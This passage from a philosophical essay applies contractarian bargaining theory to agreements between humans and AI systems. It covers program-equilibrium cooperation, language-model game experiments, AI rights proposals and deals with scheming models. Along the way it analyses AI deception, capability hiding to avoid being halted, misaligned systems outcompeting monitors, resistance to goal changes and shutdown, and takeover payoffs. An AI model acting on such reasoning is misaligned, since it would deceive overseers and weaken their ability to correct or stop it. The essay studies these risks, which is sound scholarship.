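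Gauthier has more to lose, because he wanted to show a skeptic that it is rational to be *moral*, which is more surprising than that it is rational to cooperate. He could answer that people who don't care about others have no reason to follow the wider morality. If so, the man in the alley may have no reason to be kind, but leaving the stranger alone for the sake of his own prospects doesn't make him kind.

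## Whether AI systems could be trusted to keep agreements

Gauthier's argument that cooperation is rational depends on agents being able to detect one another's dispositions. Strangers who have talked for half an hour do this somewhat better than chance. A computer program's disposition is in its code, which others can read if its owner lets them, so software might meet this condition better than people do.

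### Danielson's programs

Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned Gauthier's agents into programs that play one-shot games. According to Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Danielson wrote them in the language PROLOG so that they could recognize one another's strategies before choosing a move. He then added a new type, the reciprocal cooperator. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with her. A reciprocal cooperator does so only if the other's cooperation depends on her own, and exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. With payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when one exploits the other, the program on the left gets:

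| | Unconditional cooperator | Straightforward maximizer | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and does better whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. If rational agents choose the disposition that does best, they should therefore choose Danielson's over Gauthier's. Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster".

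Danielson answered that sparing unconditional cooperators also helps cheats. In a population of constrained maximizers, unconditional cooperators get a payoff of 2 like everyone else, so nothing prevents them from becoming more common. Once they make up more than half the population, a newcomer who always defects averages more than 2 and can invade. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving the unconditional cooperators out. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and thinks nobody would accept such a policy if it were applied to people.

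The reciprocal cooperator shows that a partner can be reliable towards some people and not others. A program that has kept every agreement with wary partners may still cheat someone who trusts it unconditionally. To rule this out, people would need to know how it treats those who cannot or will not retaliate.

### Programs that read each other

J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 studied what happens when players choose programs instead of moves. Tennenholtz called the result *program equilibrium*. For Ann and Ben, it works like this:

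1. Each of them submits a program without seeing the other's.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program and outputs "give" or "take".
3. The two outputs determine what Ann and Ben get.

Suppose Ann and Ben both submit a program that gives if the other program is an exact copy of it and takes otherwise. The texts match, so both programs give, and Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program takes and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Ann. Neither gains by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Mutual giving is still not an equilibrium of the original game.

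This resembles Gauthier's case of perfectly transparent agents, but it avoids the hardest step in his argument, which is to show that passing up a gain can be rational. Ann chooses the program with the highest payoff for her, and once she has submitted it, she has no later chance to take after Ben has given. The model assumes, however, that the program she shows is the one that will act and that she cannot replace it.

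### Cooperation without identical code

Cooperation is fragile if a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two identical programs would stop them from cooperating, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this by having programs search for proofs about each other. Such a program gives if it can prove that the other will give to it, and otherwise takes. No other program can exploit it, because whenever it proves that the other will give, the other does give.

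When two of these programs meet, both give, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs give". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and give, so the statement would be true. The programs' logic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs give. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

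The outcome depends on whether a program needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that the suspicious program always exploits the trusting one when both have the same search limit. The two programs are mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so exactly one of them must cooperate. It must be the trusting program, because the suspicious one cooperates only with a partner that also cooperates.

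Another method is to simulate the other program. If both programs do this, the simulations nest endlessly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the chain ends. This also works with programs whose code is hard to understand, as long as the simulator can run them.

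### The choice among equilibria returns

Program equilibrium leaves open which terms Ann and Ben should choose. Their shared program could have Ann always give and Ben give three times in four, which is Binmore's egalitarian outcome, or eight times in nine, which is Gauthier's. It could also leave Ben barely better off than without an agreement. Each arrangement is an equilibrium if the program takes whenever the other program is not a copy of itself. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, much like the folk theorem but without repeated play. Two programs that always take, regardless of the other's code, are also in equilibrium.

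Requiring the programs to match exactly can make the problem worse. If Ann submits a program with Gauthier's terms and Ben submits one with Binmore's, both programs take because their texts differ, even though Ann and Ben would each have preferred the other's terms to no agreement.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs and found equilibria with full cooperation, with none, and with mutual cooperation 11 times in 18. When they let successful programs spread under the replicator dynamics, every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, a better result than Tit for Tat did in Skyrms's Stag Hunt. But the result depends on which programs are available. Their game also offers only one way to cooperate, so it doesn't test how programs would settle a dispute over shares.

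### Experiments with language models

Until recently, reading an unfamiliar program was too hard for these ideas to work well outside theory. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's code, but the top three did not use the code and played randomly. Language models have made unfamiliar programs much easier to read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84.2 per cent when nearly all meaningful names in the code had been scrambled.

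The translucency condition gives a rough idea of how much such accuracy helps constrained maximizers. Suppose each party correctly classifies 88 per cent of cooperators and 88 per cent of cheats. Two constrained maximizers then recognize each other about 77 per cent of the time, and a cheat fools one 12 per cent of the time. With Ben's payoffs, constrained maximizers do better than cheats once they make up about 18 per cent of the population. At 84.2 per cent accuracy, the threshold is about 29 per cent. Both thresholds are well below the three sevenths in the earlier example. Newer models should read code even better, but the strategies in this test were not written to deceive a reader.

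In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents used the model Kimi-K2, but some were told to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped, and some only to maximize their score. In each of ten runs, the agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches they rewrote their programs after seeing their opponent's previous code. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs in an evolutionary model, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their score took over the population.

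These results are weak evidence that transparency produced cooperation, because each match was a repeated game, in which ordinary reciprocity could also have led to it. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and relied more on the history of play afterwards.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses a game played only once, with strategies written in plain language rather than code. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all, after reading a description of how the other would decide in the same position. Glass wrote nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each one to itself and to every other, for 81 decisions. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of these. The winning strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, this rule allows either sharing or keeping, and the model chose sharing.

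The tournament also included strategies from both sides of the dispute between Gauthier and Danielson. One strategy takes from unconditional sharers because they support cheats, while another punishes anyone who would take from them. When Glass let successful strategies spread, 79.6 per cent of starting populations ended up with almost no unconditional sharers. In the other 20.4 per cent, the second strategy protected them and they survived. So transparency can support cooperation whether or not trusting partners are exploited. The models only applied strategies, and the results do not show which ones they would choose.

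Readable code can also help a rival exploit it, so publishing one's code is safe only if the code resists exploitation. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a system that puts opponents' source code into a language model's prompt and asks for the program that would do best against them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a similar method in which models write a program, run it against the opponents' programs and revise it.

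### When one party is harder to read

Agreements between humans and AI systems are different, because neither side can show the other a short program that fixes what it will do. A person has no code to submit, and the closest thing a language model has to code is its weights, which are billions of numbers. Nobody can tell just by reading them whether the model will keep a promise. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got cooperative and deceptive agents from the same weights, so even someone who understood the weights perfectly would also need to know the instructions.

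Programs can cooperate despite some uncertainty. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about each other and measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other that this information removed. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure that they faced a suitable partner, cooperation first became possible at a transparency of 0.48. If 50 per cent was enough, the threshold fell to 0.14 or lower, depending on the kind of information. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

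However, one completely unreadable party is enough to prevent cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium where neither side picks a program at random, a player who can switch to any move undetected makes the best reply of the original game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the unreadable player therefore defects, so the other player also defects, no matter how readable it is.

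Gauthier's condition shows what happens between these extremes. It uses a single *q* for the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator, but humans and AI systems may differ in how easily they are fooled. Suppose an AI system always recognizes a human who is ready to cheat, while a trustworthy human mistakes a cheating AI system for a cooperator with chance *q*. Let a trustworthy human and a trustworthy AI system recognize each other with chance *p* = 0.8. If everyone has Ben's payoffs and half of each side is trustworthy, they can expect:

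| Chance *q* that a cheating AI fools a human | Constrained AI | Straightforward AI | Constrained human | Straightforward human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| **0.4** | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| **0.6** | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| **0.8** | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AI system benefits from constraint only while *p*/*q* is above 2, and in this case that threshold is the same however many humans are trustworthy. At a *q* of 0.6, the AI system does better by cheating. Humans still gain from being trustworthy then, but only while enough AI systems remain trustworthy. Once fewer than three in seven AI systems are trustworthy, a human who trusts the ones that look reliable does worse than one who never cooperates. The party that is harder to read therefore stops being constrained first, and the other party then has reason to do the same.

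To fix this, humans need better ways to tell trustworthy systems from the rest, because just becoming more trusting would raise *q* along with *p*. One way is to study behaviour. *RevengeBench* (2026), for example, tests how well models can reconstruct an opponent's program from how it plays. But Duclaux and colleagues note that a system can pass every test and still behave differently on other inputs. Testing also deters cheating only if the system cannot tell a test from a real interaction.

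The inequality can also favor the developer. A developer can test thousands of copies of a model before making an agreement with it, while the model may have only the developer's word about what will happen afterwards. The same table then applies with the roles reversed, and the developer may gain by cheating.

### Commitment without readable minds

A party whose dispositions nobody can read may still be able to commit itself by letting a mediator decide for it. Suppose Ann and Ben can each delegate their move to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator gives on behalf of both. If only one delegates, it takes on that person's behalf. When Ben delegates, Ann gets 3 by delegating and 1 by taking for herself. When he doesn't, she gets the same either way. Ann therefore never does worse by delegating than by taking for herself, and the same is true of Ben. They need to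 trust the mediator, but they don't need to know anything about each other's character.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this with six language models in four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximize its own points. Without any mechanism, all but the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs were:

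| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 |
| **Contract with payments between players** | 0.80 |

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Universal defection remained an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the models still had to settle on a better equilibrium.

For narrow agreements, such as releasing a payment when goods arrive, an AI system could hand control of the payment to a short program that both sides can check, even if the system's own weights are unreadable. This may be a better model for such agreements than Gauthier's. The arrangement works only if the system cannot bypass the program, and many promises, such as a promise to give honest advice for a year, are too open-ended to write as a program.

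## What the theories imply for bargains between humans and AI systems

Even if humans and AI systems could trust each other to keep an agreement, they would still have to settle its terms. If morality is mutual advantage, those terms depend largely on what each side could get without the other, and what AI systems could get alone is likely to grow. Mohseni (2026) models such bargains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The analysis treats a system's preferences as a summary of what the system reliably does, so it does not depend on whether AI systems have any inner life.

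### Ten units to share

Suppose humans and AI systems can produce 10 units a year together and divide them by Nash's solution. If a unit is worth the same to either side, each side gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds. Gauthier's 1986 rule again gives the same division, as does Binmore's with equal social indices. Suppose also that humans had 3 units a year before AI existed.

| If talks fail | AI fallback | Human fallback | AI share | Human share |
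|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither side can manage alone** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Only the AI systems can manage alone** | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| **Humans keep what they had before AI** | 6 | 3 | 6½ | 3½ |
| **Humans lose land and energy to the AI systems** | 6 | 1 | 7½ | 2½ |
| **Humans lose the same, but can cost the AI systems 2** | 4 | 1 | 6½ | 3½ |

In the fourth case, the agreement is peaceful, wastes nothing and gives humans more than their disagreement point, which is what they would get if talks failed. But they get only 2½, which is less than they had before AI. This can happen because bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which may be worse than where they started. Mohseni argues that people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI overlook this possibility.

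If the AI systems could secure 10 on their own, humans would have nothing to offer. If they could secure more than 10, no agreement could benefit both sides. This could happen if humans were using land and energy that the AI systems could use more productively. Humans would then be in Little's position.

AI systems are still far from this kind of independence. According to Mohseni, they would need to do all the work humans do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing. Neither condition held in November 2026, when the paper appeared. People still built and ran the chip factories, power stations and data centres.

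### Gauthier's baseline for something humans made

Gauthier judges a starting point by what each party could have expected in the other's absence. For humans, this is the 3 units they had before AI. For an AI system it is unclear, because without humans the system would not exist.

One possible baseline is what the AI systems would have had if humans had never existed, which is nothing. A bargain that starts from 0 for the systems and 3 for humans gives the systems 3½ and humans 6½. Mohseni instead defines the systems' baseline as how they would do if humans disappeared today. If they could produce 6 alone, they would get 6½ and humans 3½. The choice of baseline therefore moves 3 units from one side to the other, and the parties have no common self-interested reason to prefer either baseline.

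Both answers also cause trouble for the Lockean proviso. If the system's baseline is nothing, a developer can keep everything the system produces, or delete the system, without leaving it worse off than if humans had never existed. By the same reasoning, parents could take everything their grown children earn. But if the baseline is what the system would have with humans gone, it includes all the land and energy that humans now use. The proviso lets people harm others to avoid being worse off than they would be if those others were absent. An AI system could therefore take those resources and claim it was only restoring its own position.

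An AI system that no longer needed humans would have no more reason to accept the proviso than a landowner with a cheap and loyal army does, so the proviso would not protect humans when they most needed it.

At present, most threats between humans and AI systems are made by humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) imagines an intelligent being that wakes up to find that its designers have told it to adopt their values or be destroyed. The author would react mainly with mistrust, and asks whether we should expect artificial agents to react differently. Human feelings are weak evidence of how AI systems would react, but Gauthier's argument about the coerced worker does not depend on feelings. If an AI system behaves well only because humans could delete it, humans can rely on it only while they still have that power.

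### What Binmore's theory requires for stability

For Binmore, any lasting agreement must be an equilibrium. Suppose humans and AI systems share equally, 5 units each. In any year, the AI systems could take all 10, but humans would then stop cooperating for good and the systems would get only their fallback from then on. Whether equal sharing is stable depends on how much the systems value the next year compared with the present one:

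| AI fallback | Weight on next year that keeps equal shares stable |
|---|---|
| **0** | at least 0.50 |
| **2** | at least 0.63 |
| **4** | at least 0.83 |
| **5 or more** | no weight below 1 is enough |

As the systems become more independent, equal sharing requires more patience and eventually becomes impossible. If the parties move to Nash's terms, a weight of one half is enough again, but with a fallback of 6, those terms give humans only 2.

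Custom could slow this change. If people and AI systems shared a norm that gave humans three quarters of whatever an agreement added, humans would get 3 instead of 2 when the AI systems' fallback is 6. But Binmore expects social indices to drift until fairness matches what hard bargaining would produce, so humans would eventually lose the extra unit.

The table also assumes that humans can still punish the AI systems after the systems have taken everything. If the first attack left humans powerless, the systems could keep all 10 units every year, and valuing the future more would make the attack more attractive.

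Another problem arises while power is shifting. Suppose humans can still halt AI development and keep the present terms of 5 each. If development continues, the total will rise to 20 and the AI systems' fallback to 16, so humans will get 2 and the systems 18. Humans therefore do better by halting. Both sides would gain if the systems could promise to leave humans 6 and keep 14, but once the systems had the stronger fallback, they would do better by demanding 18. Mohseni proves a general result of this kind, and recommends finding ways to commit AI systems to future terms while humans can still halt development. Any such commitment must bind AI systems that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

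The threat to halt development also gives capable systems a reason to hide their abilities. In Mohseni's model, humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common and lose little by hiding their capability, all of them hide it, including those that care about humans. Humans then learn nothing from capability tests, and a system that hides its ability need not have bad intentions.

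### What Skyrms's models add

When several divisions are stable, the one a population reaches depends on where it starts. Developers now train AI systems to help people without asking for anything in return. Suppose this led people to expect 7 of every 10 units, and AI systems to ask for 3. The labels "human" and "AI" would then work like the colours in O'Connor's models, and the convention could last even between humans and systems of equal ability.

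But a convention cannot hold a party below its fallback, so AI systems that could get 4 alone would do better by refusing 3. If they could get 6 alone, every stable division would leave humans 4 or less. A convention that favoured humans could still give them nearly 4, about twice what Nash's solution would, so early habits may matter a good deal. AI agents have begun to take part in ordinary bargaining, where such habits form. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained on behalf of the company's employees.

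Mohseni also considers which AI systems would spread, using a model much like Skyrms's. A system is *aligned* to the extent that it gives weight to how well humans do. Suppose aligned systems leave humans a tenth of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half the misaligned systems and remove 15 per cent of their resources, misaligned systems lose 7.5 per cent on average. This is less than the 10 per cent that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread.

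With a penalty of 30 per cent, the average is 15 per cent, and a few misaligned systems would die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch fewer cheats as misalignment spreads. Once more than a third of the population is misaligned, the misaligned systems take over. As in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, a good, stable arrangement can still collapse after a large enough disturbance.

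### Whether powerful AI systems would trade or take

Barnett (2024) is more hopeful, and argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly, which would give them less reason to deceive people and could benefit both sides.

Humans and AI systems need not be equally capable for a bargain between them to work. A very able system could earn high wages and buy what it wanted. An attempt to seize power might fail or be discovered too early, and a war would destroy things the winner could have used. AI systems might also want secure property rights so they could plan for the long term. And since newer systems would eventually make each of them obsolete, they might support a norm against robbing those who can no longer defend themselves.

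The last reason is the weakest. It resembles Vanderschraaf's argument that people would protect the helpless because they may become helpless themselves, and Eriksson's reply applies too. AI systems could protect obsolete AI systems without protecting humans.

Sceptics warn against expecting AI systems to become cooperative liberals just because they are intelligent. Gauthier thought people who cooperate on fair terms come to care about one another, but this depends on human psychology. A system with very different goals might keep its agreements only while doing so served those goals. Philosophers who hope to show that it is rational to be moral may also be too quick to believe that advanced AI systems would behave morally.

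The outcome of the dispute depends on whether the AI systems would gain more by bargaining with humans than by taking what humans have, after accounting for losses from conflict. Suppose an attempt to take all 10 units would destroy 1 of them and would leave the systems with nothing if it failed. With a two-in-three chance of success, the systems would get 6 units on average. Humans would keep the remaining 9 units if the attempt failed, so they would average 3. With fallbacks of 6 and 3, Nash's solution gives the systems 6½ and humans 3½, so the systems do slightly better by bargaining. If success were certain and conflict destroyed nothing, the systems could take all 10 units, and humans would have nothing to offer in exchange for peace.

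As AI systems' chances in a conflict improve, they can demand more for keeping the peace. So Barnett could be right that they would remain peaceful even if humans ended up with very little.

In Mohseni's model, an AI system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to live that well. Their leverage is the share of its output that the system would lose without their help, plus the share it would lose in a conflict with them. Suppose a system could produce 95 per cent of its output alone and would lose another 2 per cent in a conflict. Human leverage is then 7 per cent. If AI has made resources in human hands 20 times as productive, humans need only 5 per cent of all resources to live as well as before, so the condition holds. If the system could produce 98 per cent alone and would lose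 only 1 per cent in a conflict, human leverage would fall to 3 per cent and the condition would fail.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that human work may keep its value for longer than many people expect. Even if AI systems were better at everything, their time might be so valuable that they would leave some tasks to humans, which economists call comparative advantage. Mohseni replies that humans must add more than they need to live on. The numbers of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though a horse could still pull a cart.

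Humans also compete with one another. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same labour or chips, an AI buyer can play them off against each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Leverage then belongs to those who control something the AI systems cannot get elsewhere. A small group that controlled computing might do well while everyone else fell below their former standard of living.

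Mohseni concedes that AI systems could leave humans alone if they could get what they wanted without using anything humans have. Humans would then be no worse off than before AI, even though neither side needed the other. The danger comes from systems with open-ended goals, because they could always use more land and energy.

### Contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make trade more attractive. Today, AI companies own their systems and may switch off or retrain any that pursue goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could trap humans and capable, misaligned AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The human payoff comes first:

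| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Threatening to punish the AI systems would not help much, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right against deletion would not reliably solve the problem either. Under such a right, humans who exploited a peaceful AI system might have to leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. The system would then do better by obeying and the humans by exploiting it, so nobody would attack. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, a system would have to get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans would be left with less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone. The right would then fail to produce a peaceful equilibrium.

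Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations do. For example, people might offer a system computing power in return for a cancer cure. Courts could enforce many small trades like this, and the expected value of future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. A court could not enforce one large contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the victim of a breach might no longer exist to sue.

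Suppose future trade is worth an extra 4,000 to each side, but only if both remain peaceful. Mutual peace is then worth 7,000 each, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But if one side attacks, the other still does better by attacking too, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Each side should remain peaceful if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in three. Legal rights could therefore make peace possible and even likely, but the parties would still need some trust.

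Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal is limited to AI systems of "moderate power", which have a real chance of winning a conflict but also a lot to lose. A much stronger system might need nothing from humans and have no reason to fear them. Mohseni adds that property rights support repeated trade only while trade is worth more to an AI system than breaking the law.

People could give AI systems rights and still keep the power to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that courts already balance the rights of different parties, and argues that the law could permit a shutdown that followed due process. It also suggests that AI systems may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete them at will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that AI systems have more reason to work within the law when the law takes more account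 of what they want. But a fair hearing may not satisfy a system that wants above all to continue existing.

### Offering deals to AI systems

Developers could also make deals without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses offers to misaligned systems that are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. A developer might offer such a system money or computing power to reveal its misalignment, or to help prevent a takeover by later, more dangerous systems.

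Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an early trial in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of misleading the experimenters. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish. The trial therefore shows that a model may respond to an offer, but gives little evidence that the money was the reason.

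Trust is the main obstacle. Researchers often test models in invented situations without telling them, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. If a system would accept 1 unit for certain but sees only a one-in-four chance that the developer will pay, the developer has to offer at least 4 units. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is an attempt to solve this problem. Transformer describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AI systems they have deceived in safety tests. Such a policy would restrict some useful tests, and its value would depend on developers never misusing the tag.

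If a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a system could scheme in order to have evidence to sell. Salib said in an interview with Transformer that a confession may be a bad bargain for the AI system even if the developer pays, because the developer can then retrain the system or keep it out of use. It is also unclear who would be party to the agreement, since a promise from Claude in one conversation may not bind Claude in another.

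*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why some bargaining may be hard to avoid. It compares the goals that designers give an AI system to an employment contract, which cannot cover every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts with help from courts and shared customs, and AI systems would need to learn to fill the gaps in their goals in a similar way. If designers later wanted to change the goals, a sufficiently strategic system might resist unless they "bought out" its original ones. The original goals help determine the disagreement point in such a bargain, so an early mistake in training could be hard to correct.

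Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, would give AI systems less reason to hide their goals by changing how developers respond to honesty. If a system reported that its goals differed from its developers' goals, they would first restrict and test it instead of immediately deleting or retraining it. But developers could not promise never to correct a dangerous goal, and a system that foresaw the correction might still prefer to deceive them.

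### Training AI systems to look for fair agreements

Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism as a target for alignment. When an AI system's decision affected people with conflicting interests, the system would try to work out what those people would agree to, rather than bargain for as much as it could get. Its own power would not entitle it to better terms.

The ideal agreement is again Nash's solution, and the AI system would use the same kinds of shortcut that the theory attributes to people. It could also tell when a rule no longer fits. For instance, if a town bans noise after ten at night but every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that understands the rule's purpose could recognize an exception.

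Levine and colleagues tested several language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening the protected file of a colleague it could not reach. Models that relied on rules did well in the easy cases but often failed in the hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models that simulated a bargain were almost always right but used the most computation. Those that first chose between the two methods fell in between. However, Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, and in the hard cases they based it on what the parties would agree to. The results therefore show that models can simulate a bargain when prompted, but not that the answers they reach this way are morally right.

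Although the AI system would ignore its own bargaining power, it might still reproduce inequalities between people. If one person could secure 6 units alone and another nothing, Nash's rule would give the first person 8 of 10 units and the second 2. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, which works somewhat like Gauthier's proviso. This exclusion would help people whom others had threatened, but not those whose desperation nobody had caused. They say much of their approach would work with a different standard, such as Scanlon's, under which principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

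### Mutual advantage or concern for others

Salib and Goldstein rely on mutual advantage alone. They want humans to grant AI systems rights to protect human safety, and say that whether AI systems are conscious does not matter for this purpose. Cano likewise assumes nothing about the moral status of AI systems. Most arguments for deals are also of this kind, although Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that there would be another reason to make deals if AI welfare mattered morally. Barnett (2025) goes further in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, arguing that AI autonomy has moral value beyond its practical benefits to humans.

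The proposal by Levine and colleagues also needs a moral premise. It uses mutual advantage to identify good agreements, but mutual advantage gives a system that could take everything no reason to follow them. Designers would have to train the system to care about reaching terms others could accept, and they would have to do so because they thought it right or feared the alternative.

Mohseni estimates how much a fully independent AI system would have to care about human welfare to leave humans as well off as before. Suppose the system would lose nothing through conflict, and leaving humans as well off would require it to give up 9 units of its own goal for every unit of benefit to them. It would do this only if human welfare had at least 90 per cent of the weight in its decisions. If it had to give up 99 units, the required weight would be 99 per cent. The exact figures depend on how one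 measures the two payoffs, but if the system could always find better uses for resources, the required weight would approach 100 per cent as its abilities grew. A system whose goals were easier to satisfy would need to care much less.

If AI systems remain tools with no goals of their own, the people who control them will be the stronger party. Everyone else's share will then depend on whether those people still need, fear or care about them.
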